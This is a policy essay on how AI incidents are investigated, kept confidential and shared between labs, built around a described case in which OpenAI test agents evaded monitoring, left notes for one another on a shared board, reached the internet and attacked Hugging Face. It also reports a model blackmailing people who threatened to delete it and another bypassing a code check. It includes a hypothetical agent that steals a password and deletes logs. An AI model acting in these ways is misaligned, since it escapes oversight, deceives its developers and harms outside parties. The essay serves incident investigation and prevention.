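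Some details would help attackers. A full description of how agents falsified their transcripts in July, for instance, would help them defeat similar logging. Disclosure harms whoever runs the vulnerable software, but so does secrecy, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about. Security researchers usually handle this by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Flaws in a model's behavior may take longer to fix than software bugs, so investigators might need to set a longer deadline for them.

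Transcripts can also contain personal data that an agent read after breaking into a database. One of Anthropic's models accessed several hundred rows of real data. Publishing such records would harm the people in them without teaching other developers anything. But failing to tell those people that an agent has read their data would also harm them.

The hardest decision is whether to publish admissions of error. An engineer who tells an investigator that an alert looked harmless may lose their job, and the company may lose a lawsuit. But if the law keeps the admission secret, a victim may lose evidence needed to win compensation, and other developers can't learn why a competent person thought the alert was harmless.

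### Three ways to protect what people say

Under 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)(G), nobody may use the conclusions, findings or recommendations of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident it investigated. The board's report still names the company, and a victim's lawyer can read it and look for the same facts. The rule doesn't cover the company's maintenance records, and the lawyer can still question under oath an engineer the board interviewed.

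A separate trade-secret provision requires the board to keep information confidential if a company shows that publishing it would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. Companies can't use this provision to hide data about what they released into the air.

American aviation protects people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to collect reports of such incidents. Pilots, controllers and others send them to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them and has no power to fine or ground anybody.

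If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for anyone who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

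England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in October 2023, protects what witnesses tell it. It can require people to attend interviews, and the Health and Care Act 2022 makes unauthorised disclosure of its investigation material a crime. HSSIB may pass on information to address a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, even a coroner must apply to the High Court for the material, and the court must weigh the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses and making care less safe. Courts can't use HSSIB's published reports to decide liability unless the High Court allows it.

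Of the three, HSSIB's rule would help an on-call engineer at an AI company most. The CSB's rule would prevent its conclusions from being used as evidence in a damages suit, but regulators could still obtain its interview notes. An FAA-style waiver of licence penalties wouldn't help, because AI engineers don't need a licence.

### Does protection bring in more reports?

Before 2001, an air traffic controller in Denmark who reported letting two aircraft get too close risked punishment and exposure in the press. A new law then made reports confidential and protected people who filed them from penalties. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year under the law, up from 15 the year before.

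Those two totals don't cover the same things, because controllers had begun reporting many lesser events. Reports of aircraft getting too close still roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, and a sudden rise in carelessness probably doesn't explain the increase. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the increase came from protecting controllers and how much from requiring them to report.

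The American system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and has recently received around 100,000 a year, roughly 20 times as many. Online forms, and airline programmes that forward their own pilots' reports, probably explain much of that growth. Immunity can't explain it, since it was offered from the start and has not become more generous. The choice of NASA to receive the reports may have mattered as much as immunity. The FAA had started its own reporting programme in 1975, but handed collection over to NASA because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could suspend them.

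Health care offers weaker evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. A 2005 American law made hospitals' reports to approved patient safety organisations confidential and largely kept them out of court. Fourteen years later, the inspector general of the US health department found that only 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with such an organisation. In England, staff were already sending about two million incident reports a year to a national database before HSSIB opened, without the protection that HSSIB gives witnesses.

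Protection seems to help most when an individual fears punishment for a mistake. The small size of the chemical industry's anonymous database suggests that it helps less when a company has to find time to write up an incident. The aviation evidence is therefore probably most relevant to reporting within AI companies. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were using a message board, but its leaders apparently did not. A rule against punishing anyone who raises an alarm might have been more useful there than immunity for the company.

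### Secrecy under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 protects incident reports mainly by exempting them from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and other developers can't use it to obtain them. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. With only about five frontier developers, this summary will be either too vague to learn from or specific enough for readers to guess which company had the incident.

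The secrecy of incident reports under SB 53 does little to encourage frankness, because the law doesn't bar their use as evidence and the attorney general, who may read them, also enforces it. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep a report short, and other developers can't read it.

The law has a better rule for documents that developers must publish, such as safety frameworks. A developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of material it removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing what it needs to protect, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could sensibly extend this rule to incident reports.

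### What METR lets a company remove

METR has no statute to follow, so it handles confidential information by agreement. It publishes the general terms of its access, lets the company redact non-public material, and then states whether the redactions matter. In the report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues put a paraphrase in curly brackets where OpenAI did not allow a direct quotation from an agent's reasoning. They also note that some figures are missing because OpenAI regards them as intellectual property. One agent appears as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI considered the second half of the agent's self-chosen name confidential.

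Some omissions protected other companies. OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for certain keywords, and the investigators left out the keywords that would have named outside services not yet publicly connected with the incident.

Marking each gap is good practice because readers can see where something is missing and ask about it. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. Readers cannot see those edits because they have no way to compare the final wording with the draft.

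When METR evaluated GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, it had also assured readers that redactions did not affect its conclusions. When a reader asked, Sato said METR had left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

These statements are useful because METR would badly damage its reputation by signing a false one. But they cover only the conclusions that the investigators were free to reach, which in August did not include any about OpenAI's handling of the incident. If an interviewee had mentioned in passing why staff let the June test run continue, OpenAI could have removed the remark and the statement would still have been true. There is no sign that OpenAI did this.

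OpenAI also didn't have to show that publication would harm anyone, whereas a chemical company must show this before the CSB will treat its information as a trade secret.

### Did California punish OpenAI for being candid?

Companies often worry that a frank account of an accident will be used in a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI is a good test of that worry. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, less than seven weeks after serving the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them.

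The state's lawyers made considerable use of published material:

- Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.
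- The complaint's counts of agents, as given in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), match those that Wijk and colleagues published in August, so their report is the likely source. Its count of attacker actions matches Hugging Face's own analysis.
- Headwaters Wire also reports that the state quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, and alleges that the company never put in place the continuous monitoring described there.

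Other states had already done the same. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) used OpenAI's blog post to define the July intrusion in a subpoena. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) cited Hugging Face's interim technical report, so the victim's disclosure supplied evidence too. The office wrote that the agents were after an answer key. Wijk and colleagues corrected that explanation three weeks later, so lawyers as well as engineers have reason to want a proper investigation.

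The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This was the most damaging number, and it came from something OpenAI told the state in private. Xinhua reports that the complaint contrasts it with 27 incidents disclosed publicly. OpenAI may have used a broader definition when it answered the state, so the gap doesn't prove that it hid anything. But a lawyer at another developer who reads that allegation could easily advise the company to define "loss of control" as narrowly as possible.

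The state also criticizes OpenAI for saying too little. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), this suit differs from other states' recent cases against OpenAI because it rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents, the state would have lost some of its best evidence of deception, but it could still have argued that the testing was dangerous.

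OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing detailed technical and independent reports. He also complained that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified. If he is right, the case that candour alone attracts lawsuits is weaker. Anthropic published accounts of four break-ins and later corrected its earlier, more flattering explanation, yet the suit does not name it. The comparison is loose, because none of those incidents involved hundreds of agents attacking one company for days.

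The fear of being punished for candour is therefore partly justified. Publishing gave the state useful facts. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI's alleged secrecy became a separate accusation.

An evidence bar like the CSB's would probably not have changed much. It applies to suits for damages, whereas California is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. It also protects an official investigator's findings, not a company's blog posts like OpenAI's. The bar would matter more if Hugging Face sued for damages and a public board had written the report.

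The penalties could be small. They would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants. But courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger totals, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost much more.

### Would immunity shield negligence?

The obvious objection to legal protection is that a careless company could escape liability by disclosing its mistakes. California calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. If that is right, OpenAI was careless with other people's computers and should pay for the damage. Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful, and a developer that expected immunity might spend less on isolating its tests.

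If the law protected everything that a company puts in an incident report, the company could attach every embarrassing email it had and make them all useless in court. That is a strong argument against such broad protection. It is much weaker against protecting only the investigator's conclusions and interviews, because the logs, alerts and emails would remain available and prosecutors could question the staff themselves.

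A company can still be sued and prosecuted when the law only keeps an investigator's findings out of damages suits. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Victims could not use the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's findings in their damages suits, but BP settled with them, pleaded guilty to a federal crime and paid a $50 million fine.

Even narrow protection burdens victims, mainly small ones, because if they can't use the investigator's conclusions, they have to pay experts to work out the causes again. Few small companies could afford to analyse 1,300 long transcripts. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by making developers preserve the records and give victims the relevant parts. They should also follow the FAA in excluding deliberate violations from protection, and withdraw protection from anyone who lies to the investigator.

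California writes in its complaint that it wanted OpenAI's information so that incidents could be "analyzed and prevented". That aim is reasonable, but a safety investigator who keeps files separate from the prosecutors' would have a better chance of getting a full answer, because any company has good reason to tell a prosecutor as little as it legally can.

### One report in three parts

An investigator can manage most of these conflicts by writing one report with separate parts for the public, other labs and government. Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a customer's records to a new database. The agent lacks permission to read one table, so it takes an administrator's password from an old log, uses it to enter a supplier's system, and deletes the entries that show what it did. An engineer sees an alert on Monday but mistakes it for a false alarm, and the supplier complains on Thursday.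 The investigator finds that training had rewarded agents for finishing such jobs but had not checked how they got access.

| Subject | Public | Other labs | Government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | The developer's name, the dates, what the agent did and the three-day delay | The agent's actions step by step, without customer details | The full transcript, with personal data removed unless officials need it |
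| Training | That it rewarded finished jobs, however the agent got access | The faulty reward rule and a test that reproduces the behaviour | The relevant training records |
| Security | That the agent used a stolen password and deleted log entries | How it deleted them and how to detect this | Any flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
| Decisions | That staff had no rule for when an alert should stop a job | The alert's wording and the threshold that triggered it | Who received the alert, and when |

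The public part should also contain every recommendation and the developer's reply. It has to include the failure to act on the alert, because the company would probably most like to remove that, and publishing it reveals no trade secret and helps no attacker. The part for other labs would need some safeguard against competitors using it to coordinate their business. The supplier and anyone whose data the agent read should hear about the incident directly, without waiting for any of the three parts.

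The developer could ask to move something out of the public part, but it would have to identify the harm publication would cause, and the investigator would decide. The public part would list each omission by type, with the reason for it and a date for reconsidering it. An unfixed flaw might come up for review after 90 days and a training method after a year or two.

The engineer's interview doesn't belong in any of the three parts, because even the government-only part could reach a prosecutor, as reports under SB 53 can. The investigator should keep the interview notes confidential under a rule like HSSIB's, and publish an explanation of why the alert looked harmless without naming the person who thought so.

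## How can a lesson from one lab reach its competitors?

Labs can learn from each other's public announcements. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that announcement only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A near miss has no outside victim to pressure the lab into disclosing it, and the lab can keep quiet without breaking the rules of any existing channel.

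### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The nearest thing AI developers have to the chemical industry's confidential database is an agreement among six companies. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

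- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, hacking and "model autonomy".

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as testing models and planning for incidents. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three members also used the Forum to compare signs of "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms,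 but it hasn't published a count of the items shared or an example of a change, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies learned.

Members can share near misses through this channel, but they don't have to. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does. An agent that broke out of a test would probably fall under model autonomy. But the three categories concern models and attackers, and none obviously covers a decision by on-call staff to let a test continue. As of 10 September, Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no title about the July attack, although members may have discussed it in private.

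Competitors can easily share information about distillation because they all lose when someone copies their models, and none has to admit a mistake. Reporting a near miss means admitting one, so success in sharing information about distillation is weak evidence that labs would also share near misses.

### Other channels

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would warn operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, about AI security threats, but the proposal did not cover near misses inside labs. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is probably right that people share more readily with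 those they already trust.

The AI Incident Database is open to everyone and accepts near misses. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 of its incidents, described in 3,805 reports. Most reports come from journalists, academics and official inquiries, so a near miss inside a lab appears only after somebody makes it public. In one entry, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 Amazon workers in hospital. That entry is useful to people who run warehouses, but an engineer who tests AI agents would have to search through many such cases to find a relevant one. Searching by cause is also difficult. The database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

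The OECD's common reporting framework is a template that governments and companies can use to describe incidents in the same way. It could make reports from different countries comparable, but it excludes near misses because it defines an incident as requiring actual harm.

Governments receive some reports directly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, reports that OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the July attack. But EU rules don't require developers to share lessons with one another routinely, so the notification did not have to reach any competitor.

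After a summit in September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The announcement did not establish that near misses inside labs would go through it. Each government could pass on only what it had learned from its own companies, and neither would be eager to reveal a weakness in its best models. Still, the World Internet Conference, whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps in AI governance.

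A newer body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, could help. Nvidia launched it on 27 July with 37 founding members, including Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it lacks the companies with the most relevant incidents. Forkast writes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta declined to join, whereas SAN's article is headlined *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

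Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report by 李, adds that the authority would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It is not yet publicly settled whether those rules will cover near misses, but including them now would be much easier than adding them later.

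### When does silence pay?

Labs have good reasons to share lessons with each other. They use the same benchmarks, so any developer that runs ExploitGym, the hacking test from the July incident, gives its agents the same impossible tasks. They may also hire the same outside companies to build test environments. Their reputations are also linked, because many customers and politicians won't distinguish carefully between one lab's agents and another's.

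Labs also have reasons to keep quiet. A report takes staff time, may help a rival catch up and could be used in a lawsuit. And a lab can read other labs' reports without submitting any of its own.

Suppose two labs each have a near miss that the other could learn from. Without the other's lesson, each lab has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $100 million, an expected loss of $10 million. The accident would also cost the other lab $10 million through damage to the industry's reputation, an expected loss of $1 million. Sharing a lesson costs the sending lab $3 million and removes the danger at the receiving lab. The table shows how much each lab gains, in millions of dollars, compared with neither sharing.

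| | Lab B shares | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gains 8, B gains 8 | A loses 2, B gains 10 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | A gains 10, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A is $2 million better off staying silent. The same is true for Lab B, so both stay silent and each misses the $8 million it would have gained if both had shared.

A reciprocal rule changes this by giving lessons only to labs that contribute. If Lab B shares, Lab A now gains 8 by sharing and nothing by staying silent. But if Lab A expects Lab B to stay silent, it still has no reason to share first, so the rule works only if each lab expects the other to share. The rule is also hard to enforce, because nobody can easily tell a lab that hid its near misses from one that had none, and a lab could qualify by submitting something trivial.

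A mandatory rule doesn't depend on trust, but the expected penalty has to exceed the $2 million that a lab saves by staying silent. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall short even if the state caught every lab that hid something. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would count each day of delay as a new violation, so hiding an incident for 30 days could cost a lab $30 million. Even with a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would then be $3 million, more than the lab would save. However, the report would go to the government, and Lab B would learn from it only if officials passed the lesson on.

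This result depends on the assumed numbers. If an accident at one lab cost the other more than $30 million, each lab would gain by sharing even without a rule. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities behaved as if they were in that position. AI developers may not be, since a lab could gain customers from a rival's accident. If lawsuits raised the cost of sharing from $3 million to $12 million, each lab would lose $1 million even when both shared. Neither would then want a reciprocal rule, and both would lobby against a mandatory one, although the public might still benefit from it. Legal protection for what labs share is therefore worth having alongside a duty to share it.

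### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Telling a rival that a test environment leaked doesn't help either company raise prices, so labs can probably share such lessons lawfully. The legal risk would be much greater if they also discussed prices or customers, or promised one another to delay a product.

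Even so, company lawyers are cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that some sharing is presumably already legal, but the law isn't clear enough for lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts freely. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Meserole has testified that the Forum's members were careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

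On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

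The suit is about the slowdown, not incident reports. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. A cautious lawyer could still cite the case as a reason to avoid joint safety meetings.

The request for an antitrust exemption has been unpopular in Washington. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". These objections are much weaker against telling competitors to check their test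 environments than against a joint slowdown, which would limit what customers can buy.

Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is a harder case than sharing lessons, so if guidance is enough for that, it should also be enough for a bulletin that shares lessons. Miller also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

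The best counterargument is that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not block the sharing of cybersecurity information, but companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed a law to protect such sharing. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would similarly let companies exchange information in good faith about several AI risks, including AI that evades its operators' control. It would not let them exchange information about prices or costs, and a company that relied on the protection in court would have to prove its good faith. The Just Security article supports this bill, but its authors advised the sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one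 point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

The bill would be useful for private technical discussions, and a joint pause would probably need something like it. A lab can publish a bulletin without waiting for the bill. Customers and regulators can read the bulletin at the same time as competitors, so it would be a poor way to make a secret deal.

### A sample bulletin

A bulletin about the July attack could fit on one page, like the chemical industry's Process Safety Beacon. The version below uses only published facts and leaves out how the agents broke in.

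> **AI agents in a hacking test attacked a real company**
>
> **What happened**
>
> In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. Instead, agents exchanged messages through a shared system and reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. They wanted to learn how the test was scored because they expected a check for cheating, which OpenAI had never set up.
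>
> Staff had seen warning signs since May. On 27 June an alert led them to a test run in which agents were exchanging messages, but they let it continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.
>
> **Why**
>
> Many agents had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. A shared system let them leave notes for one another. Leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the notes when testing restarted.
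>
> We don't yet know whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, or why staff let the June run continue.
>
> **What to check at your own lab**
>
> 1. Confirm that each task has a permitted solution before you give it to an agent.
> 2. Give agents a way to report an impossible task, and don't score an accurate report as a failure.
> 3. Try to reach the internet from inside the test environment rather than relying on a supplier's assurance.
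> 4. List every place where one agent can leave something that another can read. Close the ones you don't need and monitor the rest.
> 5. Write down which alerts must stop a run, who can stop it and which leader must approve a restart.
> 6. Search recent transcripts for agents that left notes for others or used access nobody gave them. If you find any, copy the evidence before you repair anything.

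The Beacon doesn't name companies, but hiding OpenAI's name would achieve little because every reader would recognise the case. The second check is the most speculative, because nobody has published a test of whether agents would use a reporting tool, but it is easy enough to try. The other five checks would be sensible even if investigators were wrong about the agents' goals, as OpenAI was at first.

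### Who would write it, read it and check the results?

The outside investigators should write the first draft, because they know which claims the evidence supports. An editor who doesn't work for any lab should then cut it to a page. The lab that had the incident could correct errors and ask to remove details that would help attackers, but it should not be able to block publication.

The Frontier Model Forum could distribute the bulletin. It already has a secure channel and lawyers who know the antitrust rules. But its members are the companies that would appear in the bulletin, so it would need to guarantee the editor's independence. It would also need to publish every issue for free, so that non-members such as SpaceXAI, the smaller developers and Chinese developers could read it.

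Speed matters, so the editor should publish a preliminary bulletin within about two weeks and a corrected one after the investigation. For the July attack, that would have meant one in early August and another in September. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives an idea of how much material there could be, so the editor would also have to be selective. Busy engineers will probably read no more than one bulletin a month, and the rest of the material could go into a searchable database.

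Staff at each lab who design tests, respond to alerts or run the shared systems that agents use must read the bulletin. The outside companies that build test environments and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute also need it. Each lab should name one executive to answer for what the lab did about the bulletin.

That executive could have 30 days to mark each check "done", "planned" with a date, or "not applicable" with a reason. The editor would publish the replies without security details. GovAI similarly wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and someone to follow up on whether they made the changes.

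A reply of "done" is weak evidence, as the chemical industry's experience with remote isolation valves showed, so an auditor should test some of the answers. With permission from a senior leader, the auditor could put an unsolvable task and a harmless note from an invented agent into a routine test, then record how long it takes staff to notice the note and the responsible leader to hear about it. OpenAI reported that its responsible leaders had still not heard about the June message board after ten days. If other labs took about that long before the bulletin but only a day afterwards, that would be good evidence that they had changed how they work. The auditor should repeat the test a year later, when some people who read the bulletin will have changed jobs.

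## Where does the comparison with chemical safety fail?

AI incidents differ from chemical accidents in at least seven ways that matter to an investigator. Most of these differences only change how investigators should work and what they should publish. Better investigation can't fix the most serious one, which is that people may not get a second chance after a severe AI accident.

### Engineers understand chemicals better than models

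When two chemicals react violently, an investigator can usually look up why. CSB's *Incident Data* (2003) covers 167 serious American accidents from 1980 to 2001 in which a reaction ran out of control, killing 108 people in total. More than 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in published literature.

Investigators cannot look up why an AI agent cheated. Ortega noted in 2025 that interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, could not reliably explain its output. The agent's behaviour can also mislead investigators. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In 86% of runs in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant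 for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18%, which is still high, but the instruction explained most of the blackmail.

The right fix depends on why the agent acted as it did. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it thinks the code slows a program down, its developer can require it to ask for approval before deleting anything. If the agent is trying to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way around that rule.

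But chemical investigators know less than the 90% figure suggests. The available records gave causes and lessons for only 20% of the 167 accidents. Investigators could use the literature to explain the reactions, but not to explain why the people running the plants had missed the hazards.

AI investigators can also make progress by testing predictions. In one case from the same essay, researchers asked the AI model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library. Errors already in the library then blocked its work, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check and left the errors unfixed. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. The researchers also let the model choose how widely someone would review its work, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review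 after bypassing the check. They concluded that the model was avoiding effort but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly working against its developer.

Investigators of AI incidents should therefore report what the agent did separately from why it did it, and state how confident they are in each explanation. Where possible, their recommendations should work under several explanations. For instance, cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders whether the agent is confused or hostile. Investigators also need to be able to reopen a case, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published initial explanations that later evidence undermined.

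### AI has few engineering codes to amend

A standard on isolation valves already existed, so the CSB could ask the American Petroleum Institute to change "should" to "shall" in it. An AI investigator often has no such document to amend. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts, found no standard even for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

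New codes could also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other".

But chemical codes had large gaps too, and investigators helped fill them. More than half of the 167 runaway reactions involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not cover. The CSB asked regulators to extend those rules, and asked four industry bodies to write new voluntary codes because the existing guidance was inadequate. An AI investigator could start the same process, though the first code would probably not last for decades.

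Until codes exist, the investigator should write to each frontier developer by name. Each recommendation should describe a testable result, such as "an agent in this environment cannot leave a message for another agent", and let the developer choose how to achieve it. Ortega would go further by letting a government agency require every relevant developer to adopt its fixes. That would avoid the long wait for voluntary adoption that followed the valve guidance, but a mandatory fix based on a wrong explanation would spread the mistake to every lab at once. Requiring a result rather than a specific method reduces that risk.

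### A handful of companies are hard to disguise

A company that shares an incident anonymously is harder to identify among the nearly 300 members of CCPS than among the roughly five frontier AI developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report named the four companies that took part and included two incidents that participants had shared anonymously. If an incident wasn't their own, staff at any of the four had a one-in-three chance of guessing which company it came from, even without technical details.

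An early proposal for AI incident sharing, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), suggested that developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. The third party can keep the developer's name from the public, but anonymity is weaker against competitors, who will often work out who had the incident as soon as they receive a useful lesson.

Losing anonymity may do little harm. Chemical companies contribute few incidents to their database even though it hides their names, and American nuclear utilities know one another's inspection grades. Anonymity has worked best for individuals, such as the pilots who report to NASA. A large AI developer employs thousands of people, so an investigator can name the company without identifying an engineer who misread an alert.

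Anonymous reporting could also work for businesses that use AI agents, because there are far more of them than frontier developers. A bank whose agent deleted the wrong files could report it to a shared database with little risk that readers would identify the bank. The reporting system should therefore take named reports from frontier developers and anonymous ones from their customers.

### The model may be gone before the report is ready

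The CSB took 15 months to report on the Monaca explosion and two years to finish its study of runaway reactions. AI developers replace models much faster. In March 2026, METR published a review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A 15-month investigation that began that March would end in June 2027. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of even a quick audit may become misleading within days or weeks.

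However, the causes of an incident can outlast the model, because a developer may use the same test environments, training methods and on-call rules for several models in a row. Wijk and colleagues point out that people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not specific to one model. For similar reasons, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of a single model at its release.

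Investigators of AI incidents can also work faster than the CSB. The outside report on the July attack came out four weeks after the investigators first arrived at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues write that an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI agents to read the transcripts, even though the agents made many errors.

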